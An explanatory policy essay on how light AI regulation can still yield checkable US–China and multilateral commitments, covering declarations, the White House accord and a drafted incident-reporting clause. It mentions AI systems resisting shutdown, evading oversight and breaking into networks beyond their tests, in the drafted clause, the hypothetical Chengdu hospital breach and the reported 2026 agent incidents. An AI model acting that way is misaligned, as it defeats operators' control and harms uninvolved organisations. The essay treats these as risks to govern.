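# How much regulation of frontier AI is enough: light rules and verifiable international commitments

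## What light regulation and a verifiable commitment mean

In November 2026 US President Donald Trump told NBC that he and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had discussed artificial intelligence during his visit to China and agreed that guardrails, at least on a minimal basis, were a good thing. Asked what a minimal basis meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which credits Reuters.

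Two rival governments can rely on each other's guardrails only if each can tell whether the other is keeping to them. Light regulation suggests the opposite, with few written rules and little inspection. Whether a government can have both is an open question in AI policy, and people disagree partly because they use "light" and "commitment" in several different senses.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as drafting a letter, writing software or operating a computer, whereas older systems did a single job. Which models count as frontier changes over time, so a law about them needs a clear cutoff. Lawmakers often use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. US documents now call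 the whole field "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order of September 29, 2026 told the government to use that term wherever the law allows. In these documents it means artificial intelligence in general, though in older writing it meant a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything.

### Three senses of "light"

Light-touch regulation is limited in scope, stringency or checking. Limited scope means few duties on few companies. Low stringency means duties that are easy to meet, such as publishing a policy whose content the company chooses. Light checking means that officials mostly rely on what the company tells them.

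Politicians who ask for light rules seldom say which of these they want. For example, news reports disagree on which adjective Trump used in his speech to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, a few hours before he met Xi. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* has him opposing "globalist" regulation, while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* has "robust". Someone who rejects globalist regulation objects to foreigners writing the rules or inspecting the laboratories and could still accept a strict American rule with American inspectors, whereas someone who rejects robust regulation objects to strict rules wherever they come from. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* prints "robust" but also reports that Trump refused to put American innovation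 under foreign control, so he may have been making both objections.

A law can cover very little and still be checked closely. Suppose that an invented country, Norland, passes a one-page AI law. Before a company releases a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, an outside laboratory must run one fixed set of tests of whether the model helps people make biological weapons, and the company must publish the score. There is no pass mark. The law applies to four companies in Norland, and not to, for example, a start-up that sells appointment software to dentists. But inspectors may enter any large data centre, compare the electricity meters and chip logs with the company's declared training runs, and have the laboratory repeat the tests on any model they choose. A company that releases a model untested pays a fine of a tenth of its yearly revenue.

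Norland's neighbour, Sudland, imposes forty duties on every business that uses AI, from staff training to bias reviews. Once a year, each firm's compliance officer signs a letter stating that the firm has fulfilled all forty, and a ministry files the letters without reading them.

Norland's law is narrow in scope and lenient, but compliance is checked closely. Sudland's law is broad in scope, with little checking. A foreign government that wants to know what the region's most capable models can do will learn something from Norland and almost nothing from Sudland. Regulation can therefore be both "not too much" and "verifiable", provided that "not too much" refers to the number and difficulty of the duties.

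Norland's law still has drawbacks. The inspectors need rare skills, and companies have reason to fear that letting them read company logs will expose trade secrets. A firm that minds officials in the building more than paperwork could reasonably call Sudland's law the lighter of the two. Norland's law also covers only the risks its drafters thought of, so it gives no assurance about a model that breaks into computer networks. The example shows that a government could combine few duties with deep checks. Whether governments that dislike the duties will accept the checks is a harder, political question.

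Proposals roughly like this exist. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion piece in the Indian Express by a defence and technology policy adviser, recommends binding national laws where the frontier laboratories operate, agreed capability levels that trigger tests before release, compulsory reporting of incidents across borders, and a scientific body to establish shared facts. Its most intrusive measure is verification like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. This would apply only to the most capable systems.

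### The forms a commitment takes

A commitment is a stated promise by a government or company to do or not do a specific thing, whether or not the promise is legally binding. For frontier AI, the main forms are joint statements, company pledges, national laws and treaties.

In a joint statement, governments say the same thing in public, which they can do in an afternoon without asking a legislature. Even then, their wording may differ. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, each side issued its own text on a new dialogue about risks and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a dialogue on SI, with the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council announced a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange "in November 2026". The change of preposition matters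 little here, but if the promise were more substantial, having two texts would lead to two interpretations of it.

A company pledge is a commitment that developers make themselves. The current American example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement between Trump and six AI firms on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: technical controls within the company, an internal team that checks whether they work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the external reviewer. Trump called the pledges "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the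 terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

National law binds every company within a country's jurisdiction, including those that would never have volunteered. The European Union's AI Act, which EU institutions recently amended, is the most comprehensive AI-specific example, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Such a law is not a commitment to other governments, but they can read it, see whether courts apply it, and know that a parliament would need time and votes to undo it. A treaty adds an obligation to other states under international law, but the United States and China have no treaty on frontier AI.

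These forms run roughly from weak to strong in legal force, but not in how well outsiders can check the promise. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a full treaty but provides for no inspectors, whereas a voluntary pledge can include an audit by people the other side trusts.

Promises without legal force can also do some good. The *Indian Express* author points to the UN's work on cyber security, where a group of government experts that first met in 2004 produced 11 voluntary norms in 2015, including one that states should not attack one another's critical infrastructure. The norms remain non-binding, but he thinks they built habits of consultation and a common language, which are of some value between adversaries. He also thinks that because AI's abilities change every few months, there may not be a decade for such habits to form.

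### Transparency, verification and enforcement

Suppose a developer promises to test each new model for the ability to break into computer networks. It writes the promise into its safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Publishing the framework, and later the test scores, is transparency, which lets outsiders know what the developer says about itself.

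Verification means checking whether a developer is keeping its commitment, using evidence beyond its own word. In an external audit, an outside body examines whether the developer follows its safety framework or the law. Pre-release testing evaluates a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before users can have it, and it serves as verification when people outside the company run or repeat the tests. Enforcement is the consequence of a discovered breach. A company can be fined or ordered to withdraw the model, and a state can face sanctions or the end of the agreement.

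Disclosure, verification and punishment can each occur without the others. A company can publish test scores that no outsider can reproduce. A government can verify some facts about a rival's data centres by photographing them from orbit, even if the rival has disclosed nothing. A state can also punish on suspicion alone, but then the suspected side gains little by behaving well.

Verification depends on how definite the promise is. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that, after the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they have yet to decide which operations count and how much human participation is enough. Even an inspector in the command centre who watched an officer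 take four seconds to approve a target list drawn up by a machine couldn't say whether China or America had kept its promise.

The choice of auditor affects how much an audit proves. According to Business Standard, the September accord neither sets up a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both receive clean reports after quite different examinations, and a reader in Beijing or Washington would not know how to compare the reports.

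### What a government is able to promise

Some promises concern only a government's own conduct. The United States can promise to answer a hotline or to keep an officer in charge of a weapon, and it needs only its own officials to cooperate. But most of what other governments want to know about frontier AI is held by the private companies that train the models. To promise that no developer will release a model before testing it, a government needs the power to make developers test. To prove that they did, it also needs the right to obtain their records and to show some of them to foreigners. If its law gives it none of these powers, it can honestly promise only to ask developers to test their models and share their records.

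Britain has run into this limit. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the developers, and Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1, which the Mondaq commentary calls a first for a major model. So a British minister could not have assured another government that the institute had examined every leading model on sale in the country. The United States is in a similar position, because both the September accord and the testing arrangements that followed Trump's executive order of June 2026 are voluntary.

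Two answers to this have some merit. The first is that a president has influence without a statute, since companies want contracts and goodwill, and six of them signed at the White House. But a foreign government can't inspect goodwill, and it has no reason to expect the next president to have as much of it. The second is that laws other than AI statutes matter too. Days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen against stifling SI, his Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get US licences, Business Standard reports. The rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips there. This is strict regulation, and it gives Washington real power over who gets computing capacity, but it doesn't provide the results of safety tests.

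China regulates AI tightly at home, according to the *Indian Express* piece, through registries of algorithms, rules for generative AI and compulsory labels on synthetic content. Beijing can thus demand more from its companies than Washington currently does from its own. But this helps an American official only if Beijing passes on the evidence in a form the official can check independently. Domestic legal power is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a verifiable promise about companies.

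### Five questions to ask of any commitment

A commitment that others can check specifies who is bound, what they must do, by when, what evidence will show they did it, and what happens if they don't. Here is how the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced on his return from China, the White House accord, and Norland's invented law compare on these five points.

| | Trump–Xi guardrails | White House accord | Norland's law |
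|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | The United States and China | Six companies | Every developer above the compute threshold |
| To do what? | Undefined | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside audit and a board review | Have one set of tests run and publish the score |
| By when? | No date | December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 | Before each release |
| Shown by what evidence? | None named | Reports to the company's own board committee | Inspections and repeat tests |
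| With what consequence? | None named | None in law | A tenth of yearly revenue |

The column for the guardrails is nearly empty because the announcement gave few specifics. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no further details on what the guardrails would look like, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The accord is easier to verify than its critics might expect, mainly because members of the administration's AI task force and the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on dates at a meeting on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor, which anyone can check if the companies name the auditor. By January 31, the companies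 are to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls, but outsiders can't check these until someone discloses what they contain. The board review has the softest wording, since each company only "will aim to" have its committee meet by that date. The accord also remains nonbinding, according to the news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that misses a date breaks no law.

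The five questions measure how checkable a promise is, not how much good it does. A company could answer all five with a trivial promise that had a clear deadline and a large fine for missing it. Governments also leave answers blank on purpose. Rivals who would quarrel over a definition can sometimes agree on a vague phrase and define it later, and without a vague first statement there may be no second one. This reason for vagueness becomes weaker with each meeting that leaves the phrase unchanged. In May 2026, when a reporter asked Trump what kind of guardrails he had discussed with Xi, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026).

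### Dates

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by summits in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Trump and Xi then met three times, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on November 19, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump issued his executive order on voluntary testing in June. The White House announced the dialogue with China on September 25, with a first exchange due by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Six companies signed the accord four days later. On November 15 the United States and nine partners, including India, signed the San Francisco Declaration on sensitive technologies and supply chains. Trump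 announced the joint guardrails on November 20. On December 3 the task force and the companies set the accord's first deadlines, and Trump and Xi were to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami later that month.

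## What governments have promised each other

Since 2023 governments have signed a series of joint texts on AI. The early ones are about the safety of powerful models, while some of the later ones are about trade in chips and minerals. The United States and China have also begun their own talks, and one of their understandings rests on an American official's television interview. Few of these promises specify what the signatories must do by a certain date, or how anyone would know they had done it.

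### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to what the UK government (2023) called a world-first declaration on frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* affirms that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing. The signatories also "encourage all relevant actors" to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The declaration thus places responsibility on developers, who did not sign it, while governments promise only to encourage them. Because it asks for "context-appropriate" transparency, a developer could publish nothing and argue that this was appropriate in its context.

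A smaller group took up testing the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies that recognised the importance of governments and developers working together. China was not among them. The number of countries fell from 28 to 10 when the subject moved from shared concern to testing. The shorter list may partly reflect whom Britain invited to that session, so it doesn't prove that China would have refused.

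The Seoul ministerial statement of May 2024 came closer to a promise that others could check. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to define when a frontier model's risk would be severe if nothing were done to reduce it, and which capabilities could create such a risk. Their examples included a model that helps terrorists make chemical or biological weapons and one that evades human oversight. They hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris. China attended the meeting but didn't sign. Companies made separate pledges at the same summit.

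Outsiders could therefore look for a list of thresholds by February 2025. The Paris statement contained no such list. Definite promises are useful partly because everyone can see, without an inspection, when governments drop them. Strictly speaking, though, the ministers broke no promise, because they had described the proposals only as an ambition.

The Paris statement was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain declined. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government, by contrast, wanted more practical clarity about global governance and more on national security.

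A year later in New Delhi, 86 countries and two international organisations signed a declaration, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a total of 91, perhaps because some joined late. ThePrint (2026) lists China, Russia, the United States and Britain among the signatories; the last two had refused to sign in Paris. According to Daily Sabah, the declaration contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities.

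The Paris refusals suggest that governments read these declarations and see some disadvantage in signing, even if the New Delhi signatures could be taken to mean nothing. The Trump administration refused the Paris declaration and accepted the New Delhi one, most likely because the second contained nothing it objected to. The emphasis had changed too, and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described the New Delhi meeting as a decisive shift from hazards to spreading AI's benefits.

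### The United Nations

The UN provides a forum and a scientific panel. In July 2026 it held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which brought together all 193 member states (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The 40-member panel, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report there.

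Neither body asks states to promise anything. The panel assesses evidence, and its co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise its work. It has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's records. It could still help with verification indirectly, by defining terms. Two rival states that want to write "severe risk" into an agreement need a definition, and each may find it easier to accept one from an international panel than from the other. But the panel itself pointed out that if states wait for such agreement, it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

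The two bodies may also be short-lived. The panel has a three-year remit, and the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers collected before Geneva, governments were the only group to put building up countries' own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This is understandable, since a country with no frontier developer has more use for data centres and training than for a promise about models that others build. But it means that the states that would have to write the safety checks are, as a group, mainly interested in building capacity.

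The panel's report also helps explain why so much attention goes to the United States and China. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. A promise that both kept would cover roughly nine-tenths of that capacity. Computing power is only a rough guide to who has dangerous models, because a developer can copy a finished model onto much smaller machines. Even so, a global agreement without the United States and China would leave out most of the places where developers could train a frontier model.

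China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters tentatively in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement to establish it, and Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Other governments have formed smaller groups, such as the one behind a declaration that Finland and Norway led in September 2026.

### Pacts about supply chains

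The United States has put most of its own diplomatic effort into Pax Silica, a State Department initiative begun in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things that AI needs. In June 2026 the United States persuaded 34 other countries and economies to join it in a statement on regulation. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, available from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, the signatories support "pro-innovation regulation" and "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state who runs the initiative, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

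This amounts to an international promise to regulate lightly, and it is as hard to check as a promise to regulate well. Suppose Sudland, the invented country with forty duties and no inspectors, signed the statement. Its ministers could say that the forty duties give investors confidence and are therefore pro-growth, and nothing in the text would prove them wrong. The European Union joined Pax Silica at the June summit and still has its AI Act, although it has postponed the act's high-risk duties by 16 months. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics find the initiative nonbinding and unfocused, though his own view is more favorable.

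The San Francisco Declaration of November 15 came out of the same initiative. The United States signed it with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. VOA (2026) reports that the signatories will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, energy systems and computer networks that AI supply chains rely on. They also call for coordinated action against economic coercion.

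The declaration does not bind model developers. A company in any of the ten countries could release a model that gives detailed help with a biological weapon, and nobody would have violated the declaration. It could still help verification indirectly, because governments that cooperate against chip smuggling have a reason to record where chips go, and those records would help show where a large training run could take place. Tanner and colleagues describe one such scheme, a US-funded platform for tracking shipments of semiconductors and minerals, which is to start as a pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities.

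When a reporter asked about the declaration, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that the technology should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and dividing countries along ideological lines. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of blockading the supply chain in the name of security. The State Department had said at Pax Silica's launch that it didn't mean to isolate any one country. Chinese officials are still likely to believe that a pact against smuggling AI technology has something to do with China, and Washington announced it four days before Trump was due to meet Xi.

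### The United States and China

Trump and Xi's first meeting of 2026, in Beijing in May, produced talk of AI guardrails, which Trump called standard but didn't describe. Before their second, at the White House on September 24, Trump ruled out new ones. He wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. But The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that at the meeting Trump resisted curbs while Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, which didn't match Trump's account of China's position.

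They nonetheless agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents. *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (The News International, 2026) reports that analysts thought this might matter more than the summit's tariff truce and coal purchases. Such a channel could plausibly matter that much in a crisis, but the two governments would first have to build it.

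Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, 2026). The two governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. Bessent said that the aim was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

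Exchanging test methods could be important because American and Chinese laboratories that measure a model's hacking ability with the same tasks can interpret each other's scores. But each side could still keep its results secret, and the US government can't promise to share results from companies that test only voluntarily.

The incident channel was not yet operational in mid-November, although Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed an emergency mechanism in September, according to VOA, which cites Reuters. Until then the two governments had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The delay alone is no sign of bad faith, since two months is a short time to set up a secure line between rivals. Still, an arrangement that depends on Bessent and He knowing each other will stop working if either loses his job, and it may fail in an emergency at night if one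 of them can't be reached.

The dialogue had a deadline because the White House had promised an exchange by November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in time, on November 19, but it is unclear whether their conversation counted. An "exchange" could mean a brief talk between the two presidents or a week of engineers comparing tests.

At the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump opposed regulation that would stifle AI but also said "we have to watch it", VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. Xi told him that the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, Trump told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super",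 so he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", NPR reports. In his NBC interview, he asked only for a minimal basis, which he did not define.

In two months, Trump went from leaving the technology exactly where it was to promising joint guardrails on it. This shift towards caution may be welcome, and Xi can reasonably take credit for having asked. But its speed also gives Chinese officials a reason to want something in writing, because a president can quickly abandon a promise he made at a press conference.

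The next opportunity to define the guardrails is the Group of 20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to come, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). In July, Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the United States had removed much of the substance from the agenda and was treating the summit as a setting for the two leaders to meet. If anyone defines the guardrails in Miami, it will probably be Trump and Xi rather than the whole group.

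### Humans in military decisions

The most specific reported result of the Shenzhen meeting concerns the military use of AI. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes both statements.

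The two sentences mean different things. Suppose a general approves an offensive on Monday, and drones then choose and attack their own targets until Friday. The general has kept the promise in the second sentence, because a human was involved in launching the operation. But he has broken the promise in the first, because the drones made hundreds of decisions with nobody involved. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether approval of the whole operation would be enough or a commander must confirm each strike.

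None of the written statements from the talks included the understanding, VOA reports. The Chinese foreign ministry's account includes the general phrase about human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz. Xi may have agreed to more than the ministry published, but if an American officer accused China of breaking the understanding, Chinese officials could answer that they had never described it that way.

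Joe Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding in Lima in November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its written summary of the meeting. The promise was better defined because the term "nuclear weapon" is clear and few people in either country could ever make the decision to use one, whereas neither government has specified which operations are "major".

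Neither promise comes with evidence, since the two countries don't let each other inspect their command systems. The lack of evidence probably matters less for the nuclear promise. A leader who hands the nuclear decision to a machine gives up his own power and risks destroying his country, so each side has some reason to believe the other without an inspection. The temptation to let machines decide is stronger in ordinary combat, where an army that waits for a human may lose to one that doesn't, so each side would want proof that the other was waiting too. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He also supports clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, because otherwise commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

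The table below compares the promises on the first four of the five questions. It omits the fifth, about consequences, because none of the promises has a known penalty for a breach. It also omits the UN dialogue and panel because they don't commit states to anything specific.

| | Who is bound? | To do what? | By when? | Shown by what evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Encourage developers to be open about dangerous capabilities | No date | None named |
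| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | 27 countries and the EU | Propose thresholds for severe risk | Before the Paris summit | The proposals themselves |
| Biden–Xi understanding (2024) | The United States and China | Keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Always | None named |
| Paris statement (2025) | About 60 countries, without the United States and Britain | Pursue broad aims such as inclusive AI | No date | None named |
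| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | About 90 countries and organisations | Nothing concrete | No date | None named |
| AI Opportunity Partnership (June 2026) | 35 countries and economies | Favour pro-growth regulation | No date | None named |
| US–China dialogue (September 2026) | The United States and China | Hold an exchange on AI | November 2026 | News that it took place |
| US–China incident channel (September 2026) | The United States and China | Alert each other to serious incidents | No time limit announced | None named |
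| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | The United States and nine partners | Cooperate against theft and smuggling, and protect supply chains | No date reported | None reported |
| Shenzhen military understanding (November 2026) | The United States and China, by the American account | Involve a human in military decisions, or in launching major operations | Always | None named |

### Rewriting one promise so that others can check it

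The promise to "alert each other to serious incidents" is the easiest of these to improve, because both governments already say they want it and it requires no inspectors. As it stands, each side decides for itself what is serious, and an alert that comes three weeks late still counts as an alert. Here is an invented version that leaves less room:

> Each government will notify the other when it learns that an AI system run from its territory has, without a government's order, either entered a computer network of a hospital, bank, power company or public authority in the other country without permission, or kept running for more than one hour after its operator tried to shut it down. The notice must arrive within 24 hours of the government learning of the incident. Duty desks at the US Treasury and China's State Council, both staffed day and night, will send and receive notices. Each notice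 will state in writing when the incident began, who operates the system, which networks it entered and whether it is still running. The receiving desk will return a numbered receipt within one hour. Both desks will log every notice and receipt and compare logs every three months. If one government finds an incident that the other failed to report, it may demand a written explanation within seven days and may publish the case if none arrives.

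Suppose an American company's coding agent, running in a data centre in Oregon, breaks into the patient records of a hospital in Chengdu. The company notices on Tuesday and tells the Treasury at 6 p.m. The Treasury must then notify Beijing by 6 p.m. on Wednesday. If it doesn't, the hospital's technicians may still find the break-in in their own records, and Chinese officials can check the log and see that no notice came. China holds this evidence itself, so it doesn't have to rely on Washington's word.

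Condition (b) is much harder to check. If a model in a Hangzhou laboratory ignores a shutdown command for two hours but affects nothing outside the building, Washington could learn that Beijing had kept quiet only through a leak or a spy. A drafter might still keep the condition, because each government would most want to hear about a system that the other side's operators can't switch off. But both sides should understand that they are trusting each other to comply.

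Even condition (a) would lead to arguments. Attackers often work through computers in third countries, and a break-in by an AI system can look much like one by a person, so Chinese investigators might be unable to show that the intruder came from Oregon. The exception for operations that a government ordered is also awkward, but neither country would sign without it, since both spy on each other's networks and won't report their own spies. A government could use the exception to excuse its silence, but only by admitting that it deliberately hacked a hospital.

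There are reasons to prefer the vague version. Each notice gives a rival information about what a company's newest model can do, and perhaps how it did it. A 24-hour limit also forces officials to report before they understand what happened, which will produce some false alarms, and a false alarm between nuclear powers is serious. Diplomats also like to be free to call about events that no drafter foresaw, but this is easy to allow by adding that either side may report anything else it considers serious. The two governments would have to weigh the first two risks against the danger of mistaking an accident for an attack.

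The clause also depends on domestic law. The 24 hours begin when the government learns of the incident, and if the Oregon company has no duty to tell anyone, the Treasury may never learn of it. American officials could then keep the promise while reporting nothing. Congress could close this gap by requiring frontier developers to report such incidents to the government within, for example, 12 hours. This would be a light rule, adding one duty for a handful of companies. A government that refuses to impose it can't offer the clause to other governments in good faith.

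## What too many rules and too few rules cost

Even a duty to report serious incidents would take some of a frontier developer's staff time and require it to give up some secrecy. Audits, pre-release reviews and limits on the pace of research would be much more burdensome. Opponents of such rules expect them to harm the public by slowing medical progress, narrowing the lead over China and reducing competition. Supporters point to 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the computers of organisations uninvolved in the tests.

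### Lost innovation

On September 22, 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" of AI, which he said many people expect to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. The next day Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States would pursue "permissionless innovation", which roughly means that developers may build and release something without first asking the government for permission. He saw no reason to pause development or constrain it with global governance, according to News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026).

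Kratsios objected mainly to "globalist" regulation, so his objection doesn't rule out a strict American law. He told other governments to regulate on behalf of their own people, as American representatives would for Americans. His position would even allow Washington and Beijing to check each other's promises, since that requires no world body. But by early December Congress had several bills and drafts and no consensus on which ideas to adopt, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

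The case for light regulation is moral as well as economic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that argues for slowing down, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a rule that delayed those cures by a year would lead to many deaths, though nobody could identify the victims. But delaying a model would not necessarily delay cures by as long, because a new drug needs years of trials whatever model suggested it, and biologists could keep using existing models while officials examined the next one.

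Economists have measured how regulation affects innovation in other industries. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied France, where many labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. A firm just below that size may have less reason to innovate, because growing would bring it under the rules. They found that such firms were less likely to innovate and responded less when demand for their products rose. Their model implied that the rules lowered innovation in France by a little over 5%, by reducing small improvements rather than radical inventions.

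The study is a better guide to companies behind the frontier than to OpenAI, which can't stay under a compute threshold without falling behind. A French firm with 49 workers can avoid the rules by not hiring another. Similarly, a company behind the frontier might stop a training run at 9 × 10^25 FLOP to stay under Norland's threshold of 10^26, and its customers would get a slightly worse model.

Two studies of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, found larger effects. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals in Europe and the United States before and after the law took effect, and found that European technology start-ups lost deals relative to American ones. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, by Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that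 the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Neither study estimated the value of the privacy that people gained.

The GDPR resembles Sudland's law more than Norland's. It imposes many duties on almost any business that holds personal data about Europeans, including app makers with one employee. So these results are a good reason to fear broad AI laws that cover dentists' booking software, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of imposing a few duties on half a dozen companies with billions of dollars each.

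### Rules that protect the companies they bind

A company can gain from a costly rule if the rule costs its challengers more. On September 15, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted barriers that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving his personal opinion and named no company, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, but Amodei had just asked for such an exemption. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

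Fixed costs are the simplest way for this to happen. Suppose an audit costs $5 million whoever the customer is. For comparison, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

| Company's yearly revenue | Share taken by a $5 million audit | Share taken by a $200 million contract |
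|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 20% |
| $50 million | 10% | 400% |

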